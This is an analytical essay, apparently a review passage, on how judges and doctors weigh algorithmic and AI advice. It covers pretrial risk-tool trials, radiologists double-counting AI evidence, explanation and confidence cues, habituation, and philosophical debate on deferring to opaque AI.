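The researchers compared the two groups to find out whether the changes were improvements. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain the same share of people who would not be arrested again if released. If the judge releases more of these people when using the PSA, fewer of them must be getting cash bail, even though nobody can identify which ones. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts for new arrests, 52.4% of the group without the PSA received a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 53.1% of the group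 with it. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Releases followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4% to 21.3%.

Neither difference is statistically significant, and Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. They call their estimates relatively precise, but a simple calculation from the same counts gives a margin of error for total mistakes of about seven percentage points either way. An effect as large as the one in the mid-Atlantic city could fall within that margin, so the trial is good evidence against a dramatic benefit but only weak evidence against a modest one.

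Missing outcomes are a problem again when estimating how the PSA would have done alone. Outcomes are missing only for people whom the PSA would have released and the judge did not, which is less than a tenth of cases, so the researchers could calculate a fairly narrow range for the PSA's results. Anywhere in that range, the PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. It showed no clear advantage in preventing new arrests. An earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues also reports that the PSA alone made significantly more mistakes in total when the outcome was failure to appear in court or violent crime.

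For new arrests, the comparison depends on how bad each error is. The judge does better than the PSA alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio the result is ambiguous, and the PSA alone was never clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried. Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta, did no better when the researchers gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose, and it also recommended cash bail too often. Showing the judge the PSA seemed worthwhile for only one group, people with a flag for violence and fairly high scores on both other risks, and the estimated gain was only about one fewer mistake per hundred cases.

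The *PNAS* paper uses only about 40% of the cases in the trial and presents its results as an illustration of its method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) had summarised a final report for the county more than a year before the *PNAS* paper came out, so the much-quoted figures are interim.

### Why the two studies disagree

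Much of the conflict comes from how strict the recommendations were.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | 1 |
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| Tool recommended detention (city) or cash bail (Dane) | 16% | 36% |
| Defendants detained (city) or given cash bail (Dane) | 17% | 25% |
| Release rates in the comparison | Equal | Each side's own |

In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Following a harsher rule tends to result in more unnecessary cash bail, even if the rule ranks defendants by risk just as well as the judge does. Local officials could have chosen a different threshold. The trial therefore shows that the PSA with Dane County's threshold would have been a poor replacement for this judge, but not whether the PSA with a looser threshold would have been a good one. Angelova and colleagues designed their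 comparison to remove this difference in harshness, so their result is about who ranks defendants better.

The Dane County judge may also have been unusual. If the county's judges vary as much as the city's did, about one in ten would beat a decent algorithm, and we can't tell from one judge's record whether this judge was one of them. The judge also had more information than the city's judges. In addition to reading the police affidavit, the judge could hear from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family, whereas the city's judges had usually decided before anyone spoke.

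The tools differ too. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from its own defendants' records and updated it several times, while the PSA uses the same weights everywhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools whose chance of ranking a random offender above a random non-offender ranged from 64% to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge has more room to improve on a tool near the bottom of that range.

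The studies also contradict each other less than the headlines suggest, because they make different comparisons. All the city's judges had the tool during the study, so nobody knows whether they would have done even worse without it. The tool may have improved their decisions even though they still did worse than the tool alone, as did most of the people in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments. The Dane County study does compare decisions made with and without the score, but for only one judge. Finding out whether a score improves a typical judge's decisions will take a randomised trial with many judges.

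Both studies also depend on police and court records, so they measure new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes. Neither study measures what a person loses by spending weeks in jail, or whether cash bail or detention prevented anything that a text-message reminder might have prevented more cheaply.

### Changing the recommendation but not the score

A score can also change what judges do without telling them anything new. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that this seems to have happened in Kentucky. From March 2011, the state scored defendants from 0 to 24 on twelve yes-or-no questions and told judges whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same.

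Before the law, judges were far less lenient than it advised. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that 90% of cases that spring were low or moderate risk, but judges let only 32% of those defendants go without money bail. After the law, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 50% relative to the trend for high-risk cases. The increase was about 40% when estimated by comparing defendants who scored 13 points, the top of the moderate range, with those who scored 14, the bottom of the high range.

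Part of the increase could have come from the prediction, because the law also told judges to consider the risk level, which some may have been ignoring. To check, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. From the jump in decisions there, she estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself still accounts for a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions for borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom a judge could recognise as low-risk without a score.

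Albright attributes this to how judges are blamed for their mistakes. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but no one can ever show that a judge jailed someone needlessly, so judges have a reason to be harsh. Once the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame if the release goes badly, which makes leniency less risky for the judge.

The data fit the blame account, but they also fit a simpler one in which judges took the law as a sign of what the state wanted and went along with it. Evidence from elections gives the blame account some support. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a contested election, judges who were running became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk people, then returned to normal after the vote. Misconduct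 hardly changed, so the extra compliance seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

An earlier version of the study, Albright (2023), found that uneven compliance among Kentucky's judges widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. The study measures what judges decided, so it cannot show whether the additional releases were good decisions. It does show that a court adopting a tool should ask who wrote the recommendations as well as how accurate the scores are. In Dane County, judges received the scores and recommendations together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

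### Sentencing and the wider record

Sentencing is harder to study because judges may lawfully consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so a judge who imprisons a low-risk burglar might agree entirely with the risk score. Since 2003, Virginia has given sentencing judges a tool that recommends keeping some low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) estimate that following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending. The estimate is tentative because it assumes that prisoners would have behaved like released people with the same score. Judges tended to depart from the recommendations in favour of married or employed offenders, but against Black offenders.

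Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study in which about 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted the AI's recommendation of an alternative to jail, compared with nearly 26% when the judge jailed them anyway. Yi-Jen Ho, who led the study, concludes that the AI identifies people who can safely avoid jail. But judges may have correctly recognized that the people they jailed were a higher risk. Jail may also have made people more likely to reoffend. The two percentages are consistent with either explanation, or both.

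Across the wider literature, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find "at most modest" effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that linked risk tools to somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending, but rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias. In Kentucky, the effect on decisions, at least, is hard to call modest. This may be because a legislature backed the recommendation there.

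Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges come to rubber-stamp the software's recommendations, as lawyers often worry they will, and in Virginia the tool's influence on sentences shrank over time. This is reassuring about automation bias, the habit of giving an AI's output more weight than the evidence warrants. However, judges in the mid-Atlantic city jailed some people against the tool's advice, and most of those judges would have done better to follow it.

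## Why do people misjudge when to follow an AI's advice?

Someone who combines evidence correctly cannot expect to do worse by seeing more of it. A doctor who gets an AI's estimate can always ignore it. She would change her decision only if the estimate made another choice look better, and as long as her probabilities are right, that choice will be better on average. The advice can still mislead her in a particular case, but over many cases she would do at least as well with the AI as without it. Even a useless AI would not make her decisions worse, because she would know to give it no weight.

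A person who weighed an AI's advice correctly would do at least as well as she would alone, since she could ignore the advice, and at least as well as the AI alone, since she could copy its answer. Yet in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI advice scored lower on average than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Most judges in one mid-Atlantic city also did worse than the tool whose advice they received. People must therefore often weigh advice wrongly.

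People can give an AI's advice too much weight (automation bias) or too little (automation neglect). A less familiar mistake is to treat the AI's reading as independent of their own when both rest on the same evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) call this signal dependence neglect in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

### Counting one shadow twice

Suppose one in ten patients sent for a chest X-ray has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A doctor sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. An AI then flags the same X-ray because of the same shadow. If the doctor treats the flag as new evidence and multiplies by six again, the odds become 36 to 9, a probability of 80%. The correct probability is still 40%, because the flag is based on the shadow the doctor has already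 counted.

A real AI would usually add some information. It might detect a second sign that the doctor missed, or its agreement might reassure her that she had read the first correctly. But she cannot easily tell how much of its evidence she has already used.

Double-counting can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI had put the probability at 20%, below the doctor's 40%. If anything, she should lower her estimate. But 20% is also above the 10% she started from, so if she treats it as independent evidence, she will multiply her odds by 2.25 and raise her estimate from 40% to 60%.

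Automation neglect does less damage than automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues show that people who make only the mistake of neglect still benefit from the AI's help. These people move their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever they change a decision, they are right to do so. They may still do worse than the AI alone. People with automation bias can move past the right estimate and change a correct decision to a wrong one.

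### Two hundred and twenty-seven radiologists

To find out which of these mistakes professionals make, Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients of Stanford's hospital. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. For each abnormality, the radiologists used a slider to give its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

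In the experiment, radiologists saw an X-ray by itself, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to histories. Some radiologists read the same X-ray under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would not remember their earlier answers.

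Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured each answer's accuracy by how closely it matched the average opinion of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai. The specialists had seen the patients' histories, which put the AI at some disadvantage.

The AI was nevertheless more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its estimates and theirs would have been more accurate than 86%. But seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%, so they had not ignored it. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by a small but statistically significant 4%.

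On average, the gains and losses from the AI's predictions roughly cancelled out. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a low probability of an abnormality, but reduced it when the probability was intermediate. They also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it among those who had been confident that the patient was clear. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not have lost accuracy in any of these groups.

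### The updating model

Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their estimates:

log [p(1 | A, H) / p(0 | A, H)] = b × log [π(A | 1, s) / π(A | 0, s)] + d × log [π(1 | H) / π(0 | H)]

Here 1 means the abnormality is present and 0 means it is absent. A is the AI's estimate, H is whatever the radiologist has seen for themselves, p is the radiologist's belief, and π is the true probability. The left side is the log of the radiologist's final odds. The middle term measures how much more likely the AI's estimate is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent, and the last term contains the radiologist's odds before they saw that estimate.

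The weight b shows how strongly the radiologist responds to the AI's evidence, and d shows how strongly they respond to their own. b is larger than d under automation bias and smaller than d under automation neglect. The letter s stands for what the radiologist takes into account when judging how informative the AI's estimate is. A radiologist who reasons correctly has b = d = 1 and sets s equal to H, so they consider what the AI adds to what they have already seen. A radiologist who double-counts leaves s empty.

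The version with s empty fitted the data far better than versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists therefore wrongly treated the AI's reading as independent of theirs, and gave it only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve. In the pneumonia example, underweighting the AI would cancel most of the double-counting, but a doctor with these weights would still end up at about 53%, on the wrong side of 50%.

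The model also predicts where the AI's help should do harm. In about a quarter of readings, a radiologist who double-counts would still move in the right direction without overshooting, and the average error in those readings fell by 9.5 percentage points. In another 22%, such a radiologist would move in the wrong direction, and the error rose by about 4 points. In the remaining half, where the model allows for either result, the error rose by about 3 points. These changes nearly cancel out, which matches the average effect across all readings.

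The researchers did not preregister this modelling, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the experimental results. The weights also describe the group as a whole, but 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

Distrust does not seem to explain why the radiologists gave the AI so little weight, since only 16% described it as inaccurate in a closing survey. Carelessness is not a good explanation either, because a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The radiologists had looked at 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, and they knew that it used only the X-ray. They had the facts they needed to notice that its reading and theirs shared evidence, but a person can notice this without knowing how much to discount the second reading.

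Other health workers have made the opposite mistake. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made them about ten times as likely to decide correctly (presumably this refers to odds), but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they had been without AI. The review adds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, which fits the idea that people defer more when they are less able to check the advice.

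### Explanations

The pooled analyses disagree about whether having an AI explain its answers helps people judge when to follow them. One reason may be that some explanations are much easier to check than others. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, five earlier studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. If a memo mentions a conviction, a judge can look it up in a minute. But if software explains that a shadow looks like pneumonia, the doctor can check that only by reading the X-ray again.

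In a 2026 experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

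Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis. The list of five raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues' counts give little support for their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when GPT-4 gave its reasoning and about 31% when it gave only the diagnosis. They followed a correct diagnosis at least as often when the reasoning contained mistakes (94%) as when it did not (91%). If they had been checking the reasoning, they would probably have hesitated more when it was faulty.

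A simpler explanation is that the advice was better. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in only 13. Among cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. But that comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, so the format itself may have helped a little.

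Lists of possible diagnoses produced a more worrying result. Doctors make these lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. But when GPT-4's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw a list followed that first choice 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

### When a citation seems to fit

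Citations should be easier to check than reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested AI answers with citations on 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer to each, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. With the AI's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

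Much depended on whether the doctor thought at least one source supported the AI. The table covers the cases where only the doctor or only the AI was right at first.

| Who was right at first | What the doctor should have done | Did so when a source seemed to support the AI | Did so when none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Switch to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor | Keep their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

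The doctors were sensible to pay attention to the sources, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support in a source, compared with 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, the same habit led doctors to abandon a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

These numbers are small, and the experiment did not randomize which answers would seem well supported. A doctor who already found a wrong answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support for it in the source, although doctors were told to judge the two separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the damage the citations caused.

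### Confidence scores and a traffic light

Another remedy is to show how confident the AI is in each answer. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an earlier experiment in which confidence scores helped people better match their trust in a model to its reliability. The AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment already gave radiologists probabilities, which are similar to confidence scores, and the radiologists did worst when the AI was uncertain. A confidence score indicates how strong the AI's evidence is, but not how much of that evidence the reader has already taken into account.

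A more elaborate version did help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a coloured traffic light based on the average rating from three language models from different families. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

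Doctors saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light was probably more useful, because it pointed to the cases that needed a second look, while a general accuracy figure is the same for every case. But the light may work less well outside the experiment. Other models may catch errors planted by researchers more easily than the errors language models tend to make, because models learn from much of the same text. If they all make the same error, the light will be green, and a doctor who takes it as independent confirmation will be double-counting again.

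### Deciding first

Many designers prefer to hide the AI's answer until the person has committed to their own, because they worry that people who see a suggestion first will adjust their view to fit it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a judgment. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when the AI's explanation came first.

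Asking people to commit first is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt automatic acceptance of an AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that these methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites a 373-participant experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods all failed, especially with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Those people are presumably among the ones who most need such methods.

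Deciding first did not protect the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study either. All of them recorded an answer before they saw the AI's, yet they still switched in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Deciding first also doesn't stop people from double-counting. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists read every X-ray alone before they saw the AI's estimates, and Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order of reading affected accuracy. A person who has committed to an answer still has to work out how much the AI's view adds.

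People sometimes make better decisions when they defer more to an AI. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, total scores did not differ significantly between doctors who saw the AI's analysis first and those who answered first. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that matters most to a patient, doctors who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. GPT-4 was better than unaided doctors at these cases, so doctors who relied on it more would tend to score higher. If the AI were weaker than the doctors, seeing its analysis first could easily lower their scores.

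A hospital choosing whether staff should decide before or after seeing the AI's advice therefore needs to know which kind of error its staff make more often. Deciding first makes more sense where people tend to accept bad advice, but it could make things worse where they tend to reject good advice, as the clinicians did in most of Campagner and colleagues' data. In either case, deciding first leaves a record of what the person would have decided alone, which the hospital needs to count how often the AI's advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

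### Workload and habit

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had no time limit and took about 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions. Hospitals and agencies often buy such tools to save time, but the tools save little if staff check every answer. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and a check takes ten minutes. Checking all 100 takes 1,000 minutes and catches at most five errors, so catching each error takes at least 200 minutes. A caseworker with a daily quota will soon stop checking. It would be unfair to blame the caseworker's psychology for this, because the manager who set the quota has in effect decided that the errors are not worth catching.

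Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly argues that short deadlines and productivity targets in government offices make it reasonable for officials to accept an AI's output routinely, especially when nobody rewards them for questioning it. Spatola also reports experiments in which tools that gave direct answers, instead of helping people deliberate, made users rely on them more over time. When such a tool later went wrong, its users missed even obvious errors. The article is a commentary that summarises these experiments briefly and contains no measurements from a working agency.

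Reliance can also decrease with use. Someone who sees an AI make mistakes early on may distrust it long afterwards, and hospital staff who get too many false alarms learn to dismiss them all. Most experiments would not detect either kind of change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took any account of it. They propose splitting the effect of using a tool over a long period into two parts:

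total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change in results when someone first gets the tool's help. The habituation effect is the difference in results between having had that help all along and getting it for the first time now. If an alarm improves nurses' decisions by five percentage points at first but by only one point after a year, habituation has reduced the benefit by four points. The nurses may have started to ignore the alarm or to obey it without thinking. Those problems need opposite remedies, so a hospital would have to look at which alarms the nurses followed.

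### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also weigh the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns. An official who expects the worst of a group might accept a high risk score for its members without question but look for reasons to reject a low one. This official's reliance on the AI could still look reasonable when averaged over everyone.

The court studies contain hints of this. Virginia judges departed from the advice in ways that disadvantaged Black offenders, and the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city reported giving weight to race. Neither finding proves that stereotypes were responsible, because a judge may know relevant facts that the data leave out. Kentucky's racial gap could have widened without any judge treating two defendants differently, if judges who saw more white defendants were also more willing to follow the law's advice. A cleaner test would give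 officials identical files and scores and change only the person's apparent race.

A stereotype can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a judge believes that young men from a certain neighbourhood are dangerous, largely because the police arrest so many of them. A defendant from that neighbourhood has a high risk score, mostly because of past arrests. The judge treats the score as independent support for the suspicion, but both partly reflect where the police patrol. An overall override rate would not reveal this, so the court would have to compare defendants with the same score across groups, and count overrides towards leniency separately from overrides towards harshness.

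## When is it reasonable to rely on an AI whose reasoning cannot be followed?

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment would have found it easier to avoid double-counting if they had known which features of an X-ray the AI was responding to, but the AI was opaque, so nobody could tell them. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether it is ever reasonable to rely on a system when its users cannot follow how it reached its output, and if so, when.

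### Three sources of opacity

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, take three sources of opacity from the technology researcher Jenna Burrell. A company may keep its system secret, as the company behind COMPAS partly does, the user may lack the expertise to read code or statistics, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, and a judge who can't read a regression table can ask a statistician for help. Neither helps when the model is too complex. A company could publish every number inside its scan-reading software, and its own engineers might still be unable to say why it flagged a particular shadow.

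Opacity also depends on the observer. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything about it that matters for judging its results. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible to know all of that. A review of Humphreys's earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives two reasons why people cannot follow a computation: it may run too fast, or no explicit algorithm may link its inputs to its outputs. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. The PSA is opaque to a judge until they look up its weights, while a large image classifier is opaque to everyone, though less so to its engineers.

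### Relying on a good record

Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can have good grounds for believing an AI's results without following its reasoning. On their view, called computational reliabilism, she is justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, if software calculates chemotherapy doses reliably, she can trust today's dose even if nobody can retrace the calculation. Developers can test the software's reliability by comparing its answers with known solutions and experimental data, and by checking that the results do not come from some quirk of the model. Its past successes and failures are also evidence of its reliability, and experts can judge whether its output makes medical sense.

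Long before AI, doctors relied on evidence that a treatment worked without knowing how. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Explanations, on the other hand, have sometimes led doctors badly wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. The theory was easy to follow, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false.

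The comparison with drugs supports relying on an AI only if the AI has been tested as carefully as a drug. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, while many AI studies measure only whether the answers are correct. A tablet is also the same in every hospital, whereas Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A good record at one hospital may therefore justify relying on an AI only at that hospital.

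### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes any use of black-box models in high-stakes decisions. She would instead use interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to read.

HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes the philosopher Boris Babic and colleagues on the difference between interpretable and explainable AI. An interpretable model makes its predictions with a transparent function. Explainable AI adds a second function that approximates a black box, but the black box still makes the predictions. Rudin objects that a hospital with a perfect approximation would not need the black box, so the approximation must be wrong in some cases, and the doctor cannot tell which.

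Durán and Jongsma add that the explaining software may itself be opaque, so the doctor needs a reason to trust it too. Their objection does not apply to a model like the PSA, which needs no separate explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions.

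Being able to read a model is most useful when it has learned something true that would be dangerous to act on. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They were less likely to die, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have discharged people who needed urgent treatment. In a readable model, a doctor can see the asthma rule and change it. Defenders of black boxes reply that the prediction was correct, and that the mistake would be using it for a decision nobody had tested it on. That seems right, but someone has to think of testing it, and seeing the rule would prompt most people to do so.

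Interpretable models can be much less accurate than black boxes at reading scans, though not at informing bail decisions. Some writers call a preference for simpler but less accurate systems a "lethal prejudice", because patients die of missed diagnoses. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, which gives designers a reason to build them. A more accurate system does no good if doctors ignore it. This is a fair point about today's doctors, though good trial results might change their minds. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and opposes black boxes that act autonomously, but not every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

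### When the doctor and the AI disagree

An AI's advice matters most when it contradicts the doctor. In an example from Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, a dermatologist is 80% sure that a patient has one skin disease, and an AI is about equally sure that it is another. Grote and Berens treat this as peer disagreement, a conflict between two equally competent judges. Philosophers had already proposed two main answers for disagreements between people. On the equal weight view, the dermatologist should become less confident and move towards the AI's opinion. On the steadfast view, she may keep her original opinion because she has a special reason to trust her own judgment.

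*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes combining a doctor's probabilities with an AI's by adding them and rescaling the total to 100%. If a dermatologist gives two diseases 80% and 20%, and the AI gives them 20% and 80%, the result is 50% each. This suggests that a biopsy is needed, though it doesn't determine the treatment. The method works only if both sets of probabilities mean the same thing. Grote and Berens warn that they often don't, because many models are overconfident and people's confidence doesn't follow the rules of probability.

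*The Deception of Certainty* compares a doctor who cannot validate the AI's answer to a layperson who must choose between two experts. The doctor's position is stranger, because she is one of the experts. A layperson could also ask both experts for their reasons, while the doctor may have only the AI's track record to go on.

Grote and Berens say that deferring to the AI would seem reasonable, especially for a novice, because the AI has probably learned from several experts. But they also argue that opacity and overconfidence leave the doctor without proper grounds for deferring, and they leave the dispute unsettled. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) therefore overstate this position in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* when they count Grote and Berens among those who favour deferring.

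Pozzi and colleagues find fault with every fixed rule. A doctor who always defers to the AI ignores what she has learned from talking to the patient. A doctor who always keeps to her own judgement will ignore correct warnings. Here Pozzi and colleagues cite an accident at the Alton Towers theme park, where a person overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. Asking another doctor takes time that an emergency patient may not have, and that doctor may propose a third treatment.

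Pozzi and colleagues describe an invented case in which an AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding, while the doctor wants only to monitor the patient. They suggest that the disagreement could lead the doctor to prescribe a short course of the drug. That may be a good choice, but its position between the two opinions is not evidence for it. A short course adds a risk of bleeding even if the clot is harmless, and it may not be enough if the clot is dangerous. Pozzi and colleagues are more persuasive when they ask what the disagreement is about. More evidence could settle a disagreement about how ill the patient is, but not one about how much risk of bleeding is acceptable.

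### Should the AI's verdict replace the doctor's reasons?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for a stronger form of deference, in which the fact that an authority on a subject believes something should replace a less expert person's own reasons instead of being added to them. The main argument for this is that when the authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you less accurate.

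Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether the same holds for AI. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems could be authorities. On the functional account Lange associates with him, an authority only needs to be better placed to provide reliable knowledge, so a system without beliefs can qualify. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI can have genuine expertise and, according to a summary by Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, allow it only a weak authority in certain contexts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that language models cannot be authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. But a nurse does well to trust a thermometer over her own hand, even though a thermometer can't take responsibility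 either.

Lange accepts that some systems may count as authorities but rejects the idea that their verdicts should replace the user's reasons. People may assume that a very accurate AI has already considered everything they know. It also shows none of the hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. And a doctor who swaps her own reasons for an unexplained verdict ends up with no reasons about the patient at all. Lange would have her treat the AI's output as one reason among others, and withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

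- the question lies outside what anyone has validated the AI for;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- she has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise she defers. In practice this is close to Zagzebski's view with a list of exceptions, because the doctor's own reasons never change the decision outside the four situations.

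Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 cases, both are right in 72 and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26, where the AI is right 18 times and the doctor 8 times. If the doctor has no other information, she should side with the AI whenever they disagree, as the argument from accuracy implies.

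But she should not forget what she thought. When she and the AI agree, their answer is right in 72 of 74 cases, or 97%. When they disagree, the AI's answer is right only 69% of the time, which may be a good reason to order another test before operating. A doctor who had let the AI's verdict replace her own opinion would not know that she needed the test. (If she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is less reassuring than 97%.)

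### The rare tenth

The example of the doctor and AI also shows how a good overall record can be misleading. Suppose the AI's 90% accuracy is an average, and it is right only 60% of the time for a rare group that makes up one patient in ten, perhaps people with unusual anatomy. It must then be right about 93% of the time for everyone else. The doctor is right 80% of the time in both groups. The table shows the number of correct decisions per 1,000 patients.

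| Who decides | 900 ordinary patients | 100 rare patients | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor, always | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| The AI, always | 840 | 60 | 900 |
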